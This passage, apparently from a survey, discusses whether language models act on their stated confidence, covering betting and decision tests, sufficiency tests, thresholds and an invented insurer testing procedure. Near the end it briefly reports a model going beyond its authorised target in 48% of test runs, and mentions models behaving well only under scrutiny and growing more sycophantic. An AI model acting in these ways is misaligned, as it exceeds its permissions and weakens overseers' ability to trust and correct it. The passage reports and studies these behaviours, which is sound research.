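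If the mismatch comes from a poor measure of belief, a model's choices about the same question should agree with each other even when the choice is posed differently, and a better measure should predict them. If it comes from instability in the model, the choices should conflict with each other as well as with the elicited confidence, and no other measure of belief should predict them well.

Pal and colleagues' results can't show whether the mismatch lies in the model or in the measurement. Consistency varied with the elicitation method, which they take as a sign that the methods don't all measure the same underlying belief. The bets agreed with each other, which suggests that something stable produced them, but that may have been the worked example in the prompt rather than a belief. Distinguishing these explanations requires many different responses to the same question.

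### One belief behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder collected such responses. They assume that for each case a model has a single hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and test whether that one number can account for everything the model says and does about the case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

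Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every case. β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. The model has a 50% chance of acting when the log-odds of z equal −α/β. For example, if β is 2 and α is −1.69, the model would act half the time at a belief of 0.70, about 75% of the time at 0.80, and about 29% of the time at 0.60. When a prompt asks for a probability, the formula treats the reply as a noisy report of z that is right on average.

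The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

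Each case came with sixteen prompts. The model had to give a numerical probability in one, choose among five levels of likelihood in two, and make a decision in the other thirteen. One decision prompt let the model set its own standard for acting, and the other twelve presented four thresholds in three forms each. For the 20% threshold in the kidney cases, the three forms were an instruction to screen if the probability was at least 20%, a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not, and a statement that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. A model that maximises its expected score should make the same choice in all three.

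Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On the test cases, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they did the reverse. Their main measure, concordance, uses pairs of patients in which the model chose to screen one but not the other. It is the share of these pairs in which the researchers had predicted a higher chance of screening for the patient the model chose to screen, so guessing gives 0.5.

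Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a general ranking of model capability. Adding a second hidden number to the formula, or making the formula more flexible, didn't improve the predictions.

In a harder test, the researchers left out one of the three forms of decision, one of the three domains, or both when fitting the formula, then predicted what they had left out. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining 60–80% of the variation. They got much worse for weaker models, so whatever linked those models' beliefs to their decisions in one setting didn't carry over to another.

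This is the best evidence against a general gap between belief and action. It counts against the instability explanation for capable models, because one number predicted their choices across forms not used in fitting. It also counts against the measurement explanation, because for the best models the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the responses together. Both explanations remain partly plausible for weaker models, because their stated probabilities predicted their hidden beliefs less well, and those beliefs predicted their actions less well.

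Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, but the strongest model showed little of this difference. Researchers who test a weaker model only with bets could therefore mistake reluctance to gamble for a general failure to act on beliefs.

### What the result means for older studies

The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of them was in Pal and colleagues' study, whose newest models were the two versions of Gemini 2.5. If the capability trend holds for betting, the best current models act against their beliefs less often than the models in that older study did.

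But nobody has shown that it holds for betting at market prices. Smolin and Wilder didn't test GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their trend gives no direct estimate for those models. Their bets also had fixed payoffs, whereas a market price might itself be evidence. Their cases may also have been easier to rank. A healthy 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with diabetes differ so much in their risk of kidney disease that almost any sensible set of responses will put them in the same order. Bets at market prices are less clear-cut because a model's belief may often be close to the price.

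The age of the models is not a full explanation either. RiskEval, the exam with negative marking, also included DeepSeek-V3.2, and models in that study almost never abstained, however heavy the penalty for a wrong answer.

The study doesn't test whether static calibration predicts any of this. It mainly compares a model's responses with each other, so a model with absurd beliefs could score perfectly by always acting on them. It ranks models by capability, which can differ from calibration, as it did in the instruction-tuned models that were more accurate but worse calibrated. The data include stated probabilities and true outcomes for every case, so they would allow a first test, but with nine models from six families, a result could arise by chance almost as easily as with Pal and colleagues' seven. All the decisions were also one-off, with no later evidence or pushback from a user.

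### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A smaller experiment in the same study supports a limited version of the instability explanation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each case without naming a number, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages.

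Smolin and Wilder also found that responses generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same passage of reasoning. Responses that followed different passages usually still predicted each other somewhat, so the model wasn't forming its beliefs entirely anew each time.

A model may form a new estimate when it bets, so part of the gap that Pal and colleagues measured could come from estimates changing between conversations, rather than from the model failing to act on its estimate. Such changes are still a problem for anyone who uses a model's measured confidence to predict its actions in a later conversation.

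### Whether actions reveal more than the stated probability

A model might also act on information that its stated probability leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al.) presents a test for this that doesn't require knowing the model's goal.

Suppose a model assigns each of 200 patients a 0.30 probability of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. When asked separately for a decision, it diagnoses heart disease in 100 patients and rules it out in the other 100. If the model based those decisions on a belief of 0.30 for each patient, both groups should contain about 30 ill patients. Caution or randomness might affect its decisions, but neither would help it tell which patients are ill. If 45 of the patients it diagnosed are ill and only 15 of the others are, the model has used information that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

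Statisticians call a number sufficient if it captures everything relevant in the data behind it. The 0.30 here is perfectly calibrated but not sufficient. An observer who knows only the stated probability predicts the disease with a mean squared error of 0.210. An observer who also knows the decisions can predict 0.45 for the first group and 0.15 for the second, which reduces the error by about 11%, to 0.1875.

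Yamin and colleagues measured this reduction on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of illness in feverish or crying children. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action | 95% interval |
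|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

A separate statistical test found that actions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. However, the interval for the reduction in error was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16, four of them on the heart-disease task. On the diabetes task, the reduction was about 30% for Llama and under 1% for the other three models. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what the models use, but that the shortfall is small for the strongest models.

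A model can fail this test without withholding anything. Suppose it always acts on its current belief, but that belief varies slightly between conversations. The probability it states in one conversation is then a noisy measure of the belief it acts on in another, so the action will carry information that the stated probability lacks. The experiment with repeated reasoning suggests that this variation can be large.

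Combining many responses can reduce the noise. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the test using the belief they had inferred from all sixteen responses, and the average violation for highly capable models was below 5% of the outcome's base rate. But they had inferred that belief partly from the decisions being tested, which makes violations harder to find, and the percentage isn't on the same scale as a reduction in error.

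Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities against the true outcomes, and the models still failed. This makes sense because recalibration would give all 200 patients in the example the same new number, so it couldn't separate the ill from the well. Calibrating a stated probability better therefore doesn't make it a more complete explanation of why a model acts as it does.

Their second test checks whether models shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as their stated probabilities rise. The shift was clear in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the choices were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and only Llama on the fever task shifted the other way. The second test is needed because a model that stated random probabilities and took random actions would pass the first test, since its actions would reveal nothing about the disease.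 Passing both tests shows only that some roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way, not that the model holds that belief.

Models that did well on these tests were not reliably better at obeying the laws of probability. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models obey the law of total probability, and no model was consistently best. Whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other seems to be separate from whether they match its actions, so a good score on one is weak evidence of the other.

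### Confidence as a willingness to commit

Stated confidence may predict a model's actions better than it predicts whether the model is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before telling them they could withdraw their answers. Each model was then given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

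Kumaran calculated two scores from the same confidence ratings. One is the chance that an answer the model kept had a higher rating than one it withdrew. The other is the chance that a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the score for keeping an answer was 0.16 higher than the score for correctness. When confidence was read from recalibrated token probabilities instead, the two scores were about equal.

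Even a perfectly calibrated model can show that difference, so it is not a fault in itself. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it withdraws every answer below 70%. Its confidence predicts withdrawal perfectly, for a score of 1. Its score for correctness is only 0.72, because some answers at 60% are right and some at 90% are wrong. The difference of 0.28 arises only because confidence fully determines whether the model withdraws an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

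Kumaran recognises this and adds a further test. For the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withdraw the answer, with a median score of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right, with a median of 0.49. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise and predicted neither. The argument depends on token probabilities capturing nearly all the evidence about correctness that stated confidence contains. That is plausible for these four models, but less so for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

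The internal activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A simple classifier used the activations from just after the model answered, before any mention of withdrawing. It scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withdraw the answer and 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran took a direction in the activations linked to low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing the activations in the remaining direction made the model withdraw more answers.

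This fits neither of Pal and colleagues' explanations neatly. The model has a stable internal state, and its stated confidence is a fair measure of that state, but the state is closer to a readiness to commit to an answer than to an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Such a model could be quite consistent but badly calibrated. Kumaran still found some information about correctness in stated confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Models also withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination.

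### A model with the wrong threshold

A model can also have a good estimate, act on it every time, and still get most of its decisions wrong because it applies the wrong threshold. For example, on an exam with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model might answer only when its confidence is at least 0.7, although the correct threshold is 0.5.

| Confidence | Number of questions | What the model does | What it should do |
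|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | abstains | abstain |
| 0.55 | 30 | abstains | answer |
| 0.65 | 40 | abstains | answer |
| 0.75 | 20 | answers | answer |

The model's confidence is higher on every question it answers than on any question it skips, so its concordance is a perfect 1. Its policy consistency is 0.30, because 70 of its 100 decisions are wrong for the confidence it reports. If that confidence is calibrated, with a calibration error of 0, the model's expected total is 10 points, compared with 25 if it followed the right threshold.

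The model would also pass the sufficiency test, since it treats questions the same way whenever its confidence is the same. Smolin and Wilder's formula would describe it almost perfectly, because α and β can place the threshold anywhere. One study could report that this model acts on its beliefs and another that it usually acts against them, and both would be correct. Changing the penalty would change the second result but not the first. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 2.33 points, the right threshold would be 0.7 and the same behaviour would have a policy consistency of 1.

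GPT-4o provides a real example. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, on which Kumaran was the lead author, told it to answer multiple-choice questions only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The researchers had first measured its confidence without an option to abstain, and recalibrated it. They then estimated the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

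threshold (%) = 1.80 × confidence (%) − 97.6

This formula leaves out a term for the difficulty of the question. At a confidence of 80%, it predicts that GPT-4o abstains half the time when the threshold is 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%. Even at a confidence of 100%, the formula gives only 82%. The factor of 1.80, where 1 would be correct, means that GPT-4o also gave its own confidence more weight than the instruction required. The factor was 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

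GPT-4o is one of the models that bet against their elicited beliefs more often than not in Pal and colleagues' tests. In the abstention task, its confidence clearly influenced its decisions, though it abstained too readily. But it moved only gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose, and confidence and threshold together left much of its behaviour unexplained.

In the same study, recalibrated token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the raw ones did, scoring 0.153 against 0.063 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. A rank correlation would not have shown this improvement, because the recalibration kept the confidence values in the same order.

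A misplaced threshold may explain some of the betting results too. If a model buys Yes only when its belief is at least 20 points above the price, and most of its beliefs are between 0 and 20 points above the price, it will bet against them most of the time. A match rate can't distinguish this model from one that ignores its beliefs. Plotting the share of Yes bets against the difference between belief and price would separate the two, because the share would rise sharply at 20 points for the first model and stay flat for the second.

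Differences in threshold don't explain the low scores for searching and for user challenges, since those tests already allow each model its own threshold. Llama's token probabilities had almost no correlation with its searches, so either its confidence didn't affect when it searched or the token probabilities were a poor measure of that confidence.

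## What to measure before a model is allowed to act

A static calibration score is still useful when the model only supplies a probability and a person or a program makes the decision. For example, an insurer's software could pay every claim that the model rates above a certain probability of being valid. The score gives no information about which claims the model would pay if it made the payments itself.

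People also use confidence to decide which answers to check by hand. This requires discrimination, which the expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues measured it in RiskEval, their exam with negative marking, by discarding the least confident answers a few at a time, recording the accuracy of the rest, and averaging those accuracies. If confidence is uninformative, the average is close to the model's overall accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.533. Its confidence and ECE imply an overall accuracy of about 0.39, so its ranking was useful despite a very poor ECE of 0.499. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.049 with an accuracy of at least 0.066, so its confidence was no better than random for choosing which answers to check.

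Treating a calibration score as evidence about a model's own decisions is an example of a wider problem, which is that benchmarks are often used without evidence of their construct validity. In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

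### A test procedure

Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle small claims. The model can pay a claim or refer it to a member of staff, which costs $10. Paying an invalid claim costs $90. If p is the probability that a claim is valid, paying has an expected cost of 90 × (1 − p), so the model should pay when

90 × (1 − p) < 10, that is, when p > 0.889.

The earlier experiments suggest these steps for testing it:

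1. **Name the decisions.** The insurer lists every action open to the model and the cost of each kind of mistake. Where nobody can put a figure on the costs, as when a user objects to an answer, a test can check only whether confidence and behaviour rise together.
2. **Elicit beliefs by at least two methods.** In the betting tests, the correlation with calibration changed sign when the researchers changed the method. The insurer should ask for a probability in a conversation that doesn't mention payment, and again alongside the decision. The second number helps to tell an unstable estimate from a decision that doesn't follow the estimate.
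3. **Run a control.** The insurer gives the model the probability and the costs and asks only for the choice. This does the job of the coin toss in the betting tests. Any worked examples should favour each action equally often.
4. **Test updates and actions on the same items.** The evidence should have a known reliability, so that nobody has to elicit likelihoods from the model.
5. **Repeat each item**, some of the time in different words.
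6. **Report the results separately.** The share of decisions on the right side, the size of the errors and the rank correlation belong beside accuracy and ECE, each with an interval.

The fourth step can distinguish a faulty update from a faulty decision when both lead to the same action. Suppose a check on receipts passes 95% of valid claims and 40% of invalid ones, and the model puts the probability that a claim is valid at 0.80. If the claim passes, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.76 / 0.84, or about 0.90, just above the threshold, so the insurer should pay. If the model moves only to 0.85 and refers the claim, its decision fits its belief and the fault is in the update. If it moves to 0.90 and still refers the claim, the update is right and the fault is in the decision. Testing updating and acting separately would not show which fault caused the referral.

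For a match rate, the interval is easy to calculate. The best rate in the betting study by Pal and colleagues was 79%, on 366 questions, so the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 366) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. Asking the same 366 questions five times doesn't make them 1,830 questions, since the repeats aren't independent. These intervals apply to one model. A test of whether calibration predicts consistency would need about 30 models.

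### Why repeated runs matter

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness turned down to zero where the model allowed it. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, the outcome consistency for a task is

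(2p̂ − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. (With only five attempts, an agent that succeeds at random half the time still averages 0.2.)

Over two years of releases, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency improved little and remained low. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

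Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, not whether it acts on its beliefs. But inconsistent results limit how often its actions can match a given belief. If a model pays the same claim in three of five runs and refers it in the other two, at most three of those choices can match any one belief.

Errors in the answer key can make an agent look miscalibrated. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' calibration looked better, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key marks its solution wrong. The insurer should check its records of which claims were valid before it attributes a high ECE to the model.

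### A sample report

Everything in this example is invented. The insurer tests a model on 400 old claims for which it knows the truth, and gets these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control: right choice when given the probability | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% |
| Accuracy in judging claims valid or invalid | 84% | 80% to 88% |
| ECE, stated probability | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
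| ECE, repeated sampling | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Average distance from Bayes' rule after the receipt check | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Decisions on the right side, by stated probability | 66% | 61% to 71% |
| Decisions on the right side, by repeated sampling | 71% | 67% to 75% |
| Expected cost of decisions on the wrong side, per claim | $3.10 | $2.60 to $3.60 |
| Rank correlation between stated probability and share paid | 0.93 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
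| Same choice in all five runs | 88% | 85% to 91% |

This model made the wrong choice by its own stated probabilities on 136 of the 400 claims, although it looks ready to work on accuracy and ECE alone. In 121 of those cases, it paid a claim it should have referred. The rank correlation is high, so its decisions depend on its confidence, and the control rules out poor arithmetic. The most likely fault is a threshold that is too low. Neither the match rate nor the rank correlation would have shown this alone.

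The insurer can also compare costs. The model paid 306 claims, 37 of them invalid, and referred the other 94, for an average cost of (37 × $90 + 94 × $10) / 400, or $10.68 a claim. Referring every claim would have cost $10 a claim. If a program had paid only the 200 claims with a stated probability above 0.889 and referred the rest, it would have paid 11 invalid claims, and the average cost would have been $7.48. That saves $3.20 a claim over the model's own decisions, with an interval from about $1.10 to $5.30, so the saving is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's decisions also cost 68 cents a claim more than referring everything, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

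### What developers report

Developers publish some of these measures in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty, meaning that the model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. In another card from 2026, Anthropic puts factual questions and false premises in a chapter on honesty, and the malicious use of agents in a separate chapter on agentic safety. A buyer can't tell from results in separate chapters whether an agent is more cautious on the tasks where it is less sure. Anthropic also reports Claude Opus 4.7's score on MASK, which comes closer to a consistency test because it checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or system prompt.

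The word "calibration" also needs care because it doesn't always refer to probabilities. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses it to judge conduct, writing of better "timing and calibration" in how the model engages with potentially harmful requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, describes a direct test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is far better evidence about action than any calibration score, but a failure rate of zero should still be reported with an interval. No failures in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and even that bound would cover only tasks like the ones in the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6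 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Testing in the deployment setting

Pal and colleagues recommend testing models mainly in the environments where they will work, whenever feasible, to avoid guessing whether results on trivia questions or bets carry over. This can be hard to do. In their hospital example, a full simulation of a clinic, with tests ordered and symptoms changing, is expensive, and privacy or ethics may rule it out. They suggest studying whether behaviour in simpler, cheaper simulations predicts behaviour in full ones. This would be similar to asking whether calibration on a benchmark predicts behaviour elsewhere, but the two settings would be more alike.

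Testing is easier for some businesses, such as the insurer, which can run the model on live claims while staff still make the actual decisions, then compare the two. At $10 a claim, 400 claims would cost $4,000. Repeating the test multiplies that cost. Five attempts at each GAIA task take 825 agent runs per model, before any rewording or simulated faults. Rabanser and colleagues also advise repeating the test over time, because databases move and tools change their formats.

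They also propose that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot, with higher minimums for agents that act without a person checking. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be worth using if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output is final.

### Leaving the decision to code

The sample insurer could skip most of these measurements and let a program apply the 0.889 threshold. An external rule also reduced losses in RiskEval. Wang and colleagues caution that stated confidence may not capture a model's actual uncertainty, but this matters less here than in a study of belief, because the number has to be useful to the program whether or not the model "believes" it.

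Writing the rule is easy when there are only two actions and the harm from each mistake is known. It is harder for an agent that repairs software, which may choose among hundreds of commands. Nobody has worked out how much harm each mistake would do, or asked the model for a probability before every step. A developer can still write rules for the few actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting files or sending money, and leave the other choices to the model.

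### Calibrating on whole agent runs

For long tasks, the rule needs a probability that the whole run will succeed, and confidence in single steps is a poor substitute. If an agent must get ten independent steps right and is 95% sure of each, its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even if each confidence level is calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore argues that the standard ECE is poorly suited to such tasks. The paper scores a run by the confidence in its last step, the average over all steps, or the lowest value. If an agent's confidence is 0.40 in the third of five steps and 0.95 in the others, those scores are 0.95, 0.84 and 0.40.

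Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead use past runs to learn how to estimate the probability of success. They record the probability of every token the agent writes and summarise the run in 48 numbers, such as how much confidence varies within a step, how it changes between steps, and features of the first and last steps. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turns these numbers into a probability of success. The version in the table uses only the most useful of the 48. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

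| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, confidence stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, learned from whole runs | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| Discrimination, stated | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Discrimination, learned | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the formula improves both ECE and discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE falls almost to zero but discrimination hardly improves, so the formula seems to have learned mainly that agents usually fail this exam. A transfer test supports that interpretation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the formula on another exam, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, discrimination was 0.645 but the ECE was 0.504. The formula ranked the runs as well as before, but its probabilities were at the wrong level for the new exam.

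A formula trained on seven datasets, not including GAIA, had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, better than the 0.142 of a formula trained on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.250 from always predicting 50%, so it would be of little help in choosing which runs to trust.

The method needs token probabilities and runs already marked as successes or failures. Zhang and colleagues used another model to mark the runs, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. For their main results, they scored each run only after it had finished, which is early enough to hold back a report but too late to stop a payment. They suggest applying the same measurements to unfinished runs. However well the method works, it improves the score that a person or program acts on but doesn't change the agent's own choices.

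### Training for self-consistency

Changing those choices takes training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for a change in how developers train language models, blame many persistent faults on judging each reply on its own. No single reply reveals that a model gives different answers to users with different opinions. They propose adding a term to the training objective that scores sets of replies together:

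usual objective + λ × (average of φ)

Here φ is 0 if the replies are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets the weight of consistency. The drift-reducing loss from the work on belief updates is also meant to improve consistency, in its case across repeated answers to one question.

One of their examples is calibration, where a model's description of itself should match its behaviour. Over repeated attempts at a question, its stated chance of success should match the share it gets right. Unlike most of their other examples, this one needs an outside answer key. They don't work out a case that pairs a probability with a decision, but it would fit the formula. For the insurer, φ would be −1 whenever the model paid a claim it gave a probability below 0.889.

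The model in that example could satisfy the rule as intended, by referring the doubtful claims, but it could also state 0.95 for every claim and pay them all as before. Pres and colleagues recognise that training can make a model consistent in a useless way, and recommend combining the new term with ordinary training or keeping the model close to its original version. In this case, developers would also need to score the stated probabilities against the outcomes.

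They raise two more objections themselves. Consistency might reduce the flexibility a model needs for some tasks, a question they leave open. It might also produce a model that follows a bad policy coherently, such as behaving well only under scrutiny. They reply that a model that describes itself reliably is easier to oversee. They expect this but have not shown it, and they cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built for the purpose.

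### Models that are consistently wrong

An objection to all these measures of consistency is that a model can do well on them and still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's.

A steady error is easier to find and correct than an erratic one. If a model states a confidence of 0.95 for a kind of claim that is valid 70% of the time, a program can replace the 0.95 with 0.70. If its decisions follow a threshold that is too low, the insurer can raise the threshold. No similar correction works for a model whose choices have no stable relation to its stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety engineers reason in the same way, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

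The reply holds only if somebody learns the outcomes. An insurer that never audits the claims it pays won't discover that 30% of one kind are invalid, and a single model handling every claim will repeat the mistake on each claim of that kind. So a consistency score should never be enough to approve a model. The insurer also needs to compare the cost of the model's actual decisions with that of the simplest alternative, which here is the $10 it would pay to refer every claim.
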